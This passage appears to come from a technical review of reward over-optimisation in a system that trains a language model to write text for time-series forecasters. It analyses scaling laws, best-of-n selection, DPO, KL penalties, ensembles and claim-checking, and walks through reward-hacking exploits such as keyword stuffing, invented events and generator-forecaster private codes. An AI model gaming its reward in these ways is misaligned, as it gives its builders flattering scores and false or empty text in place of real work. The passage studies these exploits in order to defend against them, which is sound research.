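KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.19 for n = 2 and 1.40 for n = 10. If candidates can tie, these values are upper limits. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape.

| n | KL | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
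| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In best-of-n sampling, most of the gain comes early, and the decline after the peak is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found that it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in quality, so KL figures can't be compared across methods. Gao and colleagues attribute the loss in α mainly to selection for noise, and β mostly to the extremal failure, in which the output leaves the range the proxy was trained on.

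These coefficients don't carry over to TeR-TSF, because Gao and colleagues' proxies were learned imitations of the gold model, whereas r2 is a fixed count and r1 compares forecasts with real outcomes. The shape of the curve carries over only as a hypothesis.

If developers split the same distance d into m rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd · log m. TeR-TSF also updates its scorer between rounds, but this prediction does not carry over to it because the updates add no fresh judgement. The outcomes stay the same, and the new texts are the ones that scored best under the old reward.

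### What later work has confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also occurs well outside Gao and colleagues' set-up. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites experiments by Rafailov and others in which DPO followed the same pattern, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) finds it in ordinary best-of-n selection. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that larger n increasingly favours candidates with overestimated scores. The score in that study also has two parts, one for the task and one for safety.

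Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to the picture. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K the permitted KL divergence. Allowing more drift helps only until K reaches about log M. Beyond that point, the proxy contains no more information to extract, and further optimisation risks exploiting its mistakes. Data raises the ceiling slowly. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 11% to the achievable gain.

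Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, find that as n grows in best-of-n, true quality can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. They also present a proof that average true quality can change direction at most once.

That theorem is too general as printed. Suppose true quality is 1 for texts between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. Average quality is 0.101 with one draft. If we choose the draft with the highest proxy score, average quality is 0.112 with 2 drafts, 0.015 with 10 and 0.63 with 1,000, so it rises, falls and then rises again. The theorem holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. A builder who relies on average quality having a single peak is assuming this.

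#### Weights, selection and prompts

Optimisation can change a model's weights, select among its outputs or rewrite its prompt, and Wahi (2026) compares all three in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. The paper is mainly theoretical, but it includes a case from a production system that closely resembles keyword stuffing. A new prompt that adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

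Wahi argues that none of the three methods is always the safest. Which one is safest depends largely on where the scoring flaw lies. One example has five possible outputs and two proxies. One proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which is worthless. The table gives the average true quality under best-of-n, calculated from Wahi's numbers.

| n | Flaw in rare outputs | Flaw in the most common output |
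|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

If the reward's flaw affects rare outputs, moderate selection more than doubles quality, but heavy selection then ruins it. Even choosing the better of two drafts does harm if the flaw affects something the model already writes often.

A generator that loops on one keyword belongs in the middle column, and the looping will rarely show up with two candidates per input. The stock sentence about trends and cycles belongs in the last column. If the generator already writes such sentences often, limiting the number of candidates does not protect against them.

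The KL divergence from the starting model gives only a loose limit on how much optimisation can widen the gap between proxy and true reward. If the proxy reward minus the true reward always lies within a range of width W, optimisation can increase the average difference by at most W · √(KL/2). This limit is 0.31 W when choosing the best of 2 samples and 0.84 W for the best of 10. From a KL of 2 upwards, the limit is uninformative because it is at least W, and the average difference can't increase by more than W anyway.

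### Reading TeR-TSF's own curves

Su and colleagues varied the optimisation pressure in two experiments on the Energy data. In the first, they tried 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 candidates per input, and the error was lowest at 2 and rose beyond that. In the second, they tried one to five rounds, and the error fell until the fourth round and rose at the fifth. At the chosen settings, the full system's mean squared error on Energy is 0.202, compared with 0.304 for text from the untrained generator.

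A rough calculation allows the effects of extra candidates and extra rounds to be compared. Suppose the reward stays fixed and the generator learns to write exactly like its winning drafts. Each round with two candidates then doubles the effective n, so four rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 16, and five rounds to the best of 32. Four rounds with ten candidates are equivalent to the best of 10,000. Real DPO training may have a weaker or stronger effect, and the forecaster changes between rounds, but the calculation suggests that extra candidates increase optimisation pressure much faster than an extra round does.

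Both curves have the shape that over-optimisation would produce, but they don't establish that it happened. Over-optimisation means that the proxy reward is still rising while the true goal gets worse. The paper plots only the forecast error on held-out data, not the reward or any measure of the text's accuracy or readability.

#### The explanations on offer

Su and colleagues explain the rise at the fifth round as overfitting to limited training data. This is plausible, because the training part of the Energy series has about 1,035 weeks and every round scores texts against the same outcomes. The explanation also overlaps with over-optimisation. As Gao and colleagues note, overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample and the goal is performance on new data.

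One proposed explanation for why generating more candidates widens the gap is that the best and worst texts form pairs that are too extreme. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then gets no training on finer distinctions and learns in steps that are too large. Part of this explanation is sound. The worst of ten drafts is usually worse than the worst of two, and learning to avoid a rare, terrible draft may teach the generator little about good ones. The claim about large steps is weaker, because standard DPO ignores the size of the reward difference.

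Luck in the scores is a poor explanation for the curve for candidates, although it could also mislead the generator. With the earlier standard deviations of 0.01 for quality and 0.02 for luck, the higher-scoring of two texts is actually better about 65% of the time. With ten candidates, the highest-scoring text is better than the lowest-scoring one about 85% of the time. More candidates should therefore make the preference pairs more reliable.

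Adding candidates has the opposite effect on the forecaster. A winner out of ten can carry up to 3.3 bits of hindsight about the outcome, compared with 1 bit for a winner out of two. A forecaster that had learned to rely on this hindsight would do worse at test time as the number of candidates grew, as the Energy curve shows beyond two candidates.

Chance may also explain a good deal of the variation in the curves. Su and colleagues don't report how much the error varies between repeated runs, so a rise at the fifth round alone is weak evidence of a turning point. They plotted the errors by round on the test set, then used the best setting in their other experiments. Picking the lowest of several noisy test errors favours lucky results, so 0.202 is probably a little too low.

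Su and colleagues' comparison of generators also fits more than one explanation. On the Energy dataset, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 did no better than the 1.7-billion version. Su and colleagues suspect that large models overfit such small datasets. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model gained less from optimisation than a smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Pang and colleagues, however, cite experiments outside language in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more thoroughly and earned lower true reward.

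#### Measurements that would separate them

A builder could tell these causes apart by recording r1 and r2 separately after every round, on both the training data and a validation set, and by repeating a few runs, changing one thing each time.

| Main cause | What the measurements would show |
|---|---|
| Overfitting to past outcomes | r1 keeps improving on the training data and gets worse on the validation data |
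| Keywords gained at the expense of the forecast | r2 and the total reward rise while r1 falls, even on the training data |
| A forecaster that relies on hindsight | The error falls on winning texts but rises on unselected drafts for the same weeks; with a frozen forecaster, the rise disappears |
| Extreme pairs | With ten candidates, pairing the best text with a middling one removes the rise |
| Chance | The best number of rounds or candidates changes from run to run |

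All of these concern the forecast. To find out whether the texts got worse, people would have to check samples from each round for accuracy and readability, without knowing which round each sample came from. The forecast error can't replace that check, because it was still falling up to the fourth round and the texts could have begun to deteriorate well before then.

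## Changing the reward so that exploits earn less

The prediction-error reward, r1, is the easiest part to fix, because most of the fixes reuse models and data that the system already has. Fixing the keyword score, r2, takes more work, because someone has to decide what each word implies about the data.

### Freezing the forecaster while the generator trains

TeR-TSF's generator and forecaster can develop a private code because the forecaster keeps retraining on the winning texts. CoCo (short for Context as Covariates), the system that Ram and colleagues built, trains its models one after the other instead:

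1. A language model, Qwen3-4B, reads the past values along with news or reports about the series. It writes eight forecasts, each a row of numbers.
2. A forecaster, Chronos2, makes one forecast from the past values alone and one more with each row of numbers as an extra input. Its weights stay fixed.
3. GRPO trains the language model on a reward that compares the error with the extra input to the error without it.
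4. Once the language model has finished training, it writes forecasts for the whole training set, and the forecaster trains on those.

The reward in step 3 is

r = 1 / (1 + E_with / E_without)

where both errors are absolute errors, not squared ones. Suppose the error from past values alone is 0.40.

| Error with the language model's output | Ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
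| 0.40 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 4.00 | 10 | 0.09 |

The reward always lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 means the output made no difference. Multiplying every error in a series by ten would not change the rewards.

CoCo's prompt tells the language model to write only numbers separated by commas. This format rules out several exploits, including inserting keywords, writing ungrammatical text and inventing events such as a refinery strike. But it also gives people no text to read, and providing readable text was one of the aims of TeR-TSF. A text generator can use CoCo's frozen forecaster and relative reward, but it can't use the numbers-only format to prevent these exploits.

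#### What freezing requires when the output is prose

Chronos2 can use the extra input without retraining because the input resembles its training data. At each past step, Ram and colleagues set this input to the next value of the series plus a little noise. Chronos2 can infer from this that the input runs one step ahead of the series, and so use the language model's numbers as a forecast.

Prose has no obvious equivalent. Before freezing the forecaster, the builder has to train it to use text, and Time-MMD has few original texts for that training. If the forecaster hardly reacts to text, as Nguyen and colleagues found for two other forecasters, the differences in r1 between candidates will be mostly noise.

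A less demanding repair still retrains the forecaster, but on whatever the language model writes, with no selection by outcome, as in step 4 of CoCo. In the earlier example, "notable" and "marked" would each appear as often before high values as before low ones in unselected drafts, so a forecaster trained on those drafts would learn to ignore both words.

Neither repair stops the generator from learning the forecaster's quirks. Deng and colleagues' gibberish prompts worked on models whose weights never changed.

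#### What the ratio changes

Dividing by the error without text (E_without), like the Summary Loop's subtraction, doesn't change which of two texts scores better, because E_without is the same for every candidate. But the ratio makes a difference in two ways.

Bounding the error term, which falls as the error rises, makes its trade-off with the keyword score the same in every series. With weights of 1, one of 20 keywords offsets a fall in the error term from 0.50 to 0.45, which is a 22% rise in error. Setting the keyword weight, w2, to 0.05 would reduce that rise to about 1%. However, the bound also lets a keyword offset a larger rise in error when the forecast is already very poor. When the error is three times E_without, the error term is 0.25, and one more keyword offsets a rise to four times E_without.

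If two texts have ratios of 1.5 and 1.2, DPO will train the generator towards the second, even though the forecast would have been better without either text. To avoid this, a builder could also use the ratio as a cut-off and drop every pair whose winner scores below 0.5 on the error term. Text from TeR-TSF's untrained generator made forecasts worse on average, so this rule might discard many pairs in the early rounds.

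*Image Synthesis as an Intermediate for Controllable Time Series Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses such a cut-off when generating artificial time series as extra training data. Its reward compares each edit of a series with leaving the series alone. To score an edit, the system trains new forecasters from the same fresh starting point on several successive periods. It penalises edits whose benefit varies between periods and keeps only those with a positive average reward. A scorer that starts afresh each time can't carry a code from one round to the next, but this approach requires a great deal of forecaster training.

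When E_without is close to zero, small changes in error have a large effect on the ratio. If E_without is 0.01, an extra error of 0.01 lowers the reward from 0.50 to 0.33, although the difference would not matter to a reader. One way to reduce this problem is to use both kinds of reward. *CastFlow* (2026), whose language model also writes numerical forecasts, describes a hybrid that adds a term for absolute accuracy to a term for improvement on an existing forecast.

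#### How much CoCo gained, and when it lost

Ram and colleagues measured the mean absolute error over 38 combinations of dataset and forecast length, training one model, both or neither. In the last column, the forecaster also receives a confidence signal that measures how much five of the language model's forecasts differ at each step.

| Models trained | Past values only | With the language model's forecast | With forecast and confidence |
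|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.980 | 1.028 | 1.110 |
| Language model | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.964 |
| Forecaster | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| Both | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.947 |

The language model's forecasts made Chronos2 less accurate before training and slightly more accurate after training on the relative reward. The full system's error is 3.4% below that of the original Chronos2, but about two thirds of this improvement comes from training the forecaster and does not require any input from the language model.

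The text did help the language model itself. The error of its own forecasts was 1.078 with text and 1.172 when it trained with the same reward but no text.

The reward includes no check on whether the source text is true. In a test on 1,000 artificial cases, Ram and colleagues paired the same series with a truthful description of the coming trend and with a description of the opposite trend. The truthful text lowered the error from 2.929 to 2.802, and the misleading text raised it to 3.025. The confidence signal offers little protection here. On real data, when the text was unhelpful, CoCo did worst where the language model's forecasts agreed closely, because the forecaster relied on them.

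Part of this trust may come from the training data. Most of the text was synthetic, and the language model that wrote it had access to the future values but was instructed not to reveal them. Ram and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the direction of a series from this text 55.5% of the time, close to the 53–54% for real news, so the text may reveal little about the future values.

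They also gave the language model's forecasts to forecasters that had not been used to train it. On 11 series of market prices and indices, the forecasts lowered the error of the original Chronos2 by 3.4%, but lowered the errors of two others, Toto and Moirai, by less than 0.4%. Forecasts from the untrained language model helped Toto and Moirai about as much, so training against Chronos2 had brought them almost no benefit. Toto and Moirai may make little use of any extra input, but the result is a reason to score with more than one forecaster.

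### Scoring with several forecasters

A text that exploits one forecaster's quirks should help that forecaster much more than others. In an invented example, four forecasters have squared errors of 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 and 0.21 when given text A, and 0.08, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 when given text B.

| Way of combining the four scores | Text A | Text B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster only | −0.200 | −0.080 | B |
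| Mean | −0.210 | −0.205 | B |
| Median | −0.210 | −0.245 | A |
| Worst score | −0.220 | −0.250 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | −0.217 | −0.277 | A |

Such a group of models, called an ensemble, should need only modest extra computation. Chronos2 has about 120 million parameters, compared with the generator's 1.7 billion, and makes a forecast in about 11 milliseconds. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that ensembles need too much computation, but its argument is about scorers that are large language models.

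#### What ensembles achieved with learned rewards

The best-known evidence comes from reward models, which are language models trained to predict human preferences. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the small model T5, differing only in their random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning.

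In one test, they used the scores to pick the best of many summaries. A larger reward model then compared each pick with a summary from the starting model. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single scorer, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared an origin, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. How the scores were combined mattered less than whether the members shared an origin, and the plain mean was usually among the best methods. For forecasters, the equivalent would be using different architectures and text encoders, since five copies of one design would probably share too many quirks.

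The ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble's score, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. All the scorers in the ensemble gave these features high scores, so disagreement between them didn't reveal the problem. They suggest that an ensemble's uncertainty estimates are accurate near familiar examples but too low far from them.

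Forecasters could agree for the wrong reasons too:

- If they all average the word vectors, as TeR-TSF's does, they all give scrambled text the same score as the original. At least one of them has to take word order into account.
- A report of an invented refinery strike could push every forecast up. If prices then rise, all the forecasters reward it.
- Every forecaster's score depends on the same outcome, so a text that was right by luck looks good to all of them.

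#### Discounting uncertain scores

Several papers from 2026 refine the penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for a cautious score:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

E is the average over the possible values of the reward, here the four forecasters' scores, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With a very large β the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the worst score. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.1, text A scores −0.210 and text B −0.224, so A ranks higher. The amount of caution depends on β, which the builder has already chosen, but the formula still can't detect an error that all the forecasters share.

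For shared errors, a penalty for unusual text is more promising. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty designed to be small for text the generator normally writes and large for atypical text. This would penalise gibberish or a draft that repeats one keyword, but not the stock sentence about trends and cycles, because that sentence is typical.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value by 1 + λU, where U combines disagreement among models with disagreement among simulated human raters. This doesn't work directly on r1, because r1 is negative and the division would raise the score of uncertain text. With λU = 1, for example, a score of −0.20 would become −0.10. CoCo's reward is always positive, so it doesn't have this problem.

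Heavy discounting may also make an agent worse at its real task. Singha tested the method on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent could collect points from three trap squares instead of heading for the goal. Visits to the traps fell by 93.6% compared with a standard method, but the average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.23. Singha regards the low reward as intended because the extra points came from the traps. However, reaching the goal was worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent often failed to reach it.

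A text generator could fail in a similar way. Suppose a useful text earns 0.56 on CoCo's scale, but the forecasters disagree about its effect enough to make λU = 0.2. The discount lowers its reward to 0.56/1.2 = 0.47. A bland text that changes no forecaster's prediction causes no such disagreement, so its reward stays at 0.50, higher than the useful text's. The discount should therefore be small enough that text that improves the forecast still earns more than bland text. No one has published a test of any of these discounts on text written for a forecaster.

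### Crediting a keyword only when its claim is true

The simplest fixes for the keyword score are to count each listed word only once and to cap the total. Both take almost no effort, but neither distinguishes true statements from false ones.

A stronger repair gives credit for a keyword only when the text uses it to make a claim that the data supports. Each word then needs a rule. For "peak", applied to weekly gasoline prices, the rule could be:

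1. Find each statement that a peak did or did not occur, and the week it refers to.
2. A stated peak is true if that week's price is the highest within four weeks on either side, and at least 10 cents above the lowest price on each side.
3. The first true statement of a peak earns one point. A false statement loses one point.
4. A true denial, or a mention with no week attached, earns nothing.

Suppose the last nine weekly prices are 3.08, 3.12, 3.20, 3.31, 3.42, 3.36, 3.25, 3.18 and 3.15 dollars. The price in week 5 is 34 cents above the lowest earlier price and 27 cents above the lowest later one, so it counts as a peak.

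| Statement | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| "The price reached a peak in week 5." | 1 | 1 |
| "The price reached a peak in week 8." | 1 | −1 |
| "There was no peak in these nine weeks." | 1 | −1 |
| "The market follows a pattern with a peak in each cycle." | 1 for "peak" | 0 |
| "The price may reach a peak next month." | 1 | 0 |

The last statement concerns the future, so the rule leaves it to r1.

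The deduction in step 3 discourages guessing. Without it, naming a random week could raise the score but never lower it. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses c points, a claim raises the expected score only if its probability of being true is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for c = 1 and 75% for c = 3.

The 10-cent margin should be a fixed amount that matters to readers. If it were a fraction of the standard deviation of recent prices, it would shrink when prices were flat, and one-cent movements would count as peaks. With a fixed margin, a generator describing a flat series gains nothing by inventing a peak. A similar rule for "stable", such as a range of less than 5 cents, would let the generator earn credit for saying that prices were stable.

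#### What the rule costs

Someone has to write a rule for every word, which is difficult for some words. Seasonality in a weekly series should repeat from year to year, but the forecaster's 96 weeks of history cover less than two years, so the checker would need older data. It is hard to say what would make a claim of "momentum" false. The rule for "peak" can't confirm a peak in the latest four weeks, which are probably the ones readers care about most.

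The program must also identify the claims in each sentence. Matching fixed patterns would miss phrasings such as "prices topped out in May". A language model could handle more phrasings, but it would sometimes misread them, and training could push the generator towards phrasings whose misreading raises the reward. The builder could instead have the generator list its claims in a fixed format beside the prose, but this would require a check that the prose and the list agree.

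Claim-checking would make the keyword score harder to earn with false statements, but it wouldn't make the text informative. A generator could still name one real peak, one real trough and one real decline in every text without mentioning the event that matters. TeR-TSF doesn't test the claim-checking rule.

### Scoring a random part of the list

Another fix is to hide part of the keyword list at each training step, so that the generator can't rely on any particular word. The evidence for this comes from training with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model checks each answer against. The reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

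*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step, always keeping at least three criteria. It uses the same subset for all 16 answers to a prompt, since otherwise an answer could win by being scored on easier criteria. The two candidates in a DPO pair would need to share a subset for the same reason.

A stronger judge that was not used in training graded answers to new questions, to check whether the answers had really improved. The table gives the average share of criteria the answers met late in training, according to that judge.

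| Model and subject | Full rubric | About 30% removed | About 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

TeR-TSF uses the smaller model as its generator. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

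Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the larger model's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. In medicine, removing about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good.

#### Why it should help less with keywords

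A rubric mixes shallow criteria, such as clear organisation, with criteria that require a correct answer. Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut satisfying only the shallow criteria becomes unreliable under dropout, so answering the question is a more reliable way to score. But every item in a keyword list has the same shortcut, mentioning the word, so a text with all 20 keywords gets full marks on every subset.

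Suppose text A contains three of the 20 keywords and text B contains the same three plus two more. If the program hides ten keywords at random, both of B's extra words are hidden 24% of the time. The two texts then tie on keywords, and the forecast error determines which earns the higher reward. In the other 76% of cases, B has the higher keyword score. Averaged over many steps, each text's keyword score, measured as a share of the visible list, is the same as it would be with no keywords hidden.

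Some of the rubrics contained criteria that resembled keyword checks. One required the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another required two medical terms to appear at least twice each. Yang and colleagues don't report separate results for these criteria.

Random removal probably makes more sense after claim-checking, when each keyword requires a different true statement. Related words should then be removed together. If "rise", "growth" and "rebound" can all be earned with the same statement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are missing only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a group raises that to 50%. Yang and colleagues removed criteria of similar meaning together, which improved the stronger judge's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons.

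### Adding checks for truth and fluency

Two more scores could fill gaps left by the repairs so far. A fluency score would penalise scrambled sentences, which r1 and r2 in TeR-TSF can't detect. A truth score would cover claims that contain no listed keyword. But both scores are also proxies, and training will exploit their flaws too.

Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries of news articles using an ensemble of models that judged whether the article supported the summary. The summaries quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Because a vague summary is hard to contradict, every model in the ensemble gave vague summaries high scores, so the ensemble was little better than a single model.

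How the reward counts true claims affects which shortcut it favours. Suppose one text makes a single safe claim ("Prices changed over the period") and another makes ten claims, nine of them true. If the score is the share of claims that are true, the first text gets 1.0 and the second 0.9. If the score is the number of true claims minus the number of false ones, the first gets 1 and the second gets 8, but a text listing 50 trivial true facts gets 50. One compromise is to use the share of true claims as the score but require a minimum number of specific claims, with dates or amounts.

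The checker can test claims about the series against the data, but it needs a source to test claims about outside events. If a generated text attributes a change to a refinery strike, the checker has to look for the strike in the original news text. Many stretches of Time-MMD have no such text. In those periods, a strict checker would reject every statement about outside events, including the true ones, and the generator would learn to describe only the numbers. This may be the right outcome for a system without web access, since the generator has no way to get information about a strike that isn't in its prompt.

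Fluency works better as a minimum standard than as something to maximise. The sentences to which a language model assigns the highest probability tend to be stock phrases, so rewarding higher probability would favour the sentence about trends and cycles. The builder could measure how probable the untrained generator's drafts are and reject only texts less probable than nearly all of them. Texts above that threshold would earn no extra reward for being more probable. Penalties for specific patterns, like those in the Summary Loop, can also be added, but each catches only an exploit that someone has already noticed.

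If the builder adds these scores to the reward, their total should be too small to outweigh a worse forecast. The system in *Image Synthesis as an Intermediate for Controllable Time Series Generation* caps its side scores for this reason. Even with the cap, a false text can still earn the highest reward if it improves the forecast enough. If readers will rely on the text, a false claim should disqualify a candidate, even if that makes the forecast less accurate.

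## Restraining the optimiser

Even a repaired reward will have flaws that its designers haven't found. Other methods leave the reward as it is and limit how much optimisation can change the generator.

### What the KL penalty does to keyword stuffing

The usual restraint is the KL penalty, which Wang and colleagues include in the standard objective for training on human feedback. The exact solution to this objective, which DPO also uses, multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, where r is the reward and β is the penalty's weight. If two texts for the same input lead to the same forecast error, only their keywords change their relative odds. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 0.05 per keyword, one extra keyword multiplies a text's odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65, and ten extra keywords multiply them by e^5, or about 148.

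The stock sentence about trends and cycles contains 10 of the 20 invented keywords. Suppose the untrained generator puts this sentence in 1% of its texts, the other 99% contain no keywords, and the forecast errors are all equal.

| β | Factor for one extra keyword | Factor for ten | Texts with the stock sentence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.65 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
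| 0.1 | 1.65 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

The penalty discourages stuffing but doesn't prevent it, and it is larger for text that the untrained generator rarely writes. If the untrained generator would write the bare keyword list once in a million drafts, then at β = 0.1 the trained one would write it about 2% of the time. The penalty for the stock sentence is much smaller because the generator already uses it.

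Raising β weakens the incentive to forecast well along with the incentive to use the stock sentence. Keeping the stock sentence below 2% of texts would require a β of about 0.71. On the Energy data, training on r1 lowered the error by 0.070 on average. An advantage of that size doubles a text's odds at β = 0.1 but raises them by only 10% at β = 0.71. Leaving β at 0.1 and cutting w2 to 0.14 would hold the stock sentence to the same 2% and still double the odds of the better forecast. If the builder knows which score is causing the problem, changing that score's weight is better than raising β.

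A single β also can't suit every series. At β = 0.1, the average gain from r1 training corresponds to a factor of more than three million in Climate, where the gain is 1.500, but only 1.01 in Traffic, where it is 0.001.

The penalty does preserve the relative odds of outputs that differ in quality but receive the same reward. Wang and colleagues call a group of such outputs an "equivalence class". In TeR-TSF, "Prices fell in March and rose in June" and the same sentence with the months swapped form such a class. Because their rewards are equal, the exact solution keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference policy. If the untrained generator wrote the true version three times as often as the false one, the trained generator would too.

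This protection depends on which model serves as the reference. A builder who trains in rounds might reset the reference to the latest generator before each round. With a fixed reward, four of these rounds at β = 0.1 have the same solution as one round at β = 0.025, so a single keyword multiplies the odds by 7.4 instead of 1.65. Keeping the original generator as the reference avoids this.

### What β does in DPO

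The factors above apply if training uses the size of the reward. GRPO changes them because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation before the penalty is applied. DPO changes them even more in a system like TeR-TSF, where the reward only determines which text is preferred.

In the earlier case, the text with one more keyword wins 84% of its comparisons. The DPO loss is then smallest when σ(βh) = 0.84, where h is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the two texts' relative odds. If the generator learned only this average tendency and trained until the loss stopped falling, that factor would be (0.84/0.16)^(1/β), which is more than ten million at β = 0.1. If the text with more keywords always won, the loss would have no minimum, because increasing h would always lower it.

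Training normally ends long before that. β mainly controls how soon a pair stops influencing the generator. A pair's influence falls to about half its initial strength once the odds have changed by a factor of e^(1/β), which is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. Su and colleagues used a β of 0.1, so most pairs probably stay close to their initial influence throughout training, and the learning rate and number of passes through the data may restrain the generator more than β does.

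A builder therefore can't infer the drift from β and should measure it. To estimate the KL divergence, the builder can sample a few hundred texts from the trained generator, compute each text's log-probability under both models, and average the differences.

### When a small divergence hides a large exploit

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

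In an invented example, the chance that a text's reward exceeds t is 1/t³ for any t of at least 1, and the average reward is 1.5. For some high threshold t, training raises the share of texts with rewards above t from 1/t³ to 1/t, but leaves the relative frequencies within that group and within the rest unchanged.

| Threshold t | Share above it before | Share above it after | KL divergence | Rise in average reward |
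|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 1% | 0.08 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000001% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1.5 |

In the last row, the average reward has doubled, yet 999 texts in 1,000 are of the kind the generator wrote before. If the extreme rewards are errors, true quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, for any average reward, some policy achieves it with arbitrarily small divergence. They don't prove that training finds such a policy, and they think it more likely that training would increase both reward and divergence.

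With light tails, the possible gain in reward approaches zero as the divergence does. If the error is also independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. It looks doubtful for a keyword score, because the easiest way to gain a keyword may be to make a false claim.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two language reward models, though they didn't train a generator against either. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous in one model. A search for high-scoring strings found only modest rewards in extremely improbable text. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and gain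 less than 0.03 in average reward. The fall in quality that Gao and colleagues measured therefore probably has another cause, and Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence between error and quality.

#### Whether TeR-TSF's reward has this problem

r1 cannot exceed 0, and r2 cannot exceed 1 if only distinct keywords count, so the total reward cannot exceed w2. r1 has no lower limit, but the generator cannot exploit this because a terrible forecast lowers the reward. The upper limit rules out the failure in the table but not ordinary exploitation, since the stock sentence spread to 60% of texts under a bounded reward.

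If repeats count, only the maximum length of a text limits r2. Kwa and colleagues note that rewards over a finite set of texts can't be strictly heavy-tailed, but can be so in effect if the largest values are large enough. A text that repeats "peak" 2,000 times scores 100. If the untrained generator falls into this loop once in a million drafts, raising the rate to one in 100 adds 1.0 to the average reward, as much as covering the whole list in every text. At β = 0.1, the penalty for this change is only 0.008. The exact solution raises the rate further, so that almost every draft is a loop.

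Counting distinct words removes the problem, but bounding the error term needs more thought. Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping a reward can do harm when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as in stock trading. CoCo's bounded reward gives 0.09 to a text that multiplies the forecast error by ten and 0.01 to one that multiplies it by 100. A planner might consider the second text far worse, yet the rewards differ by only 0.08.

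### Stopping where the path turns

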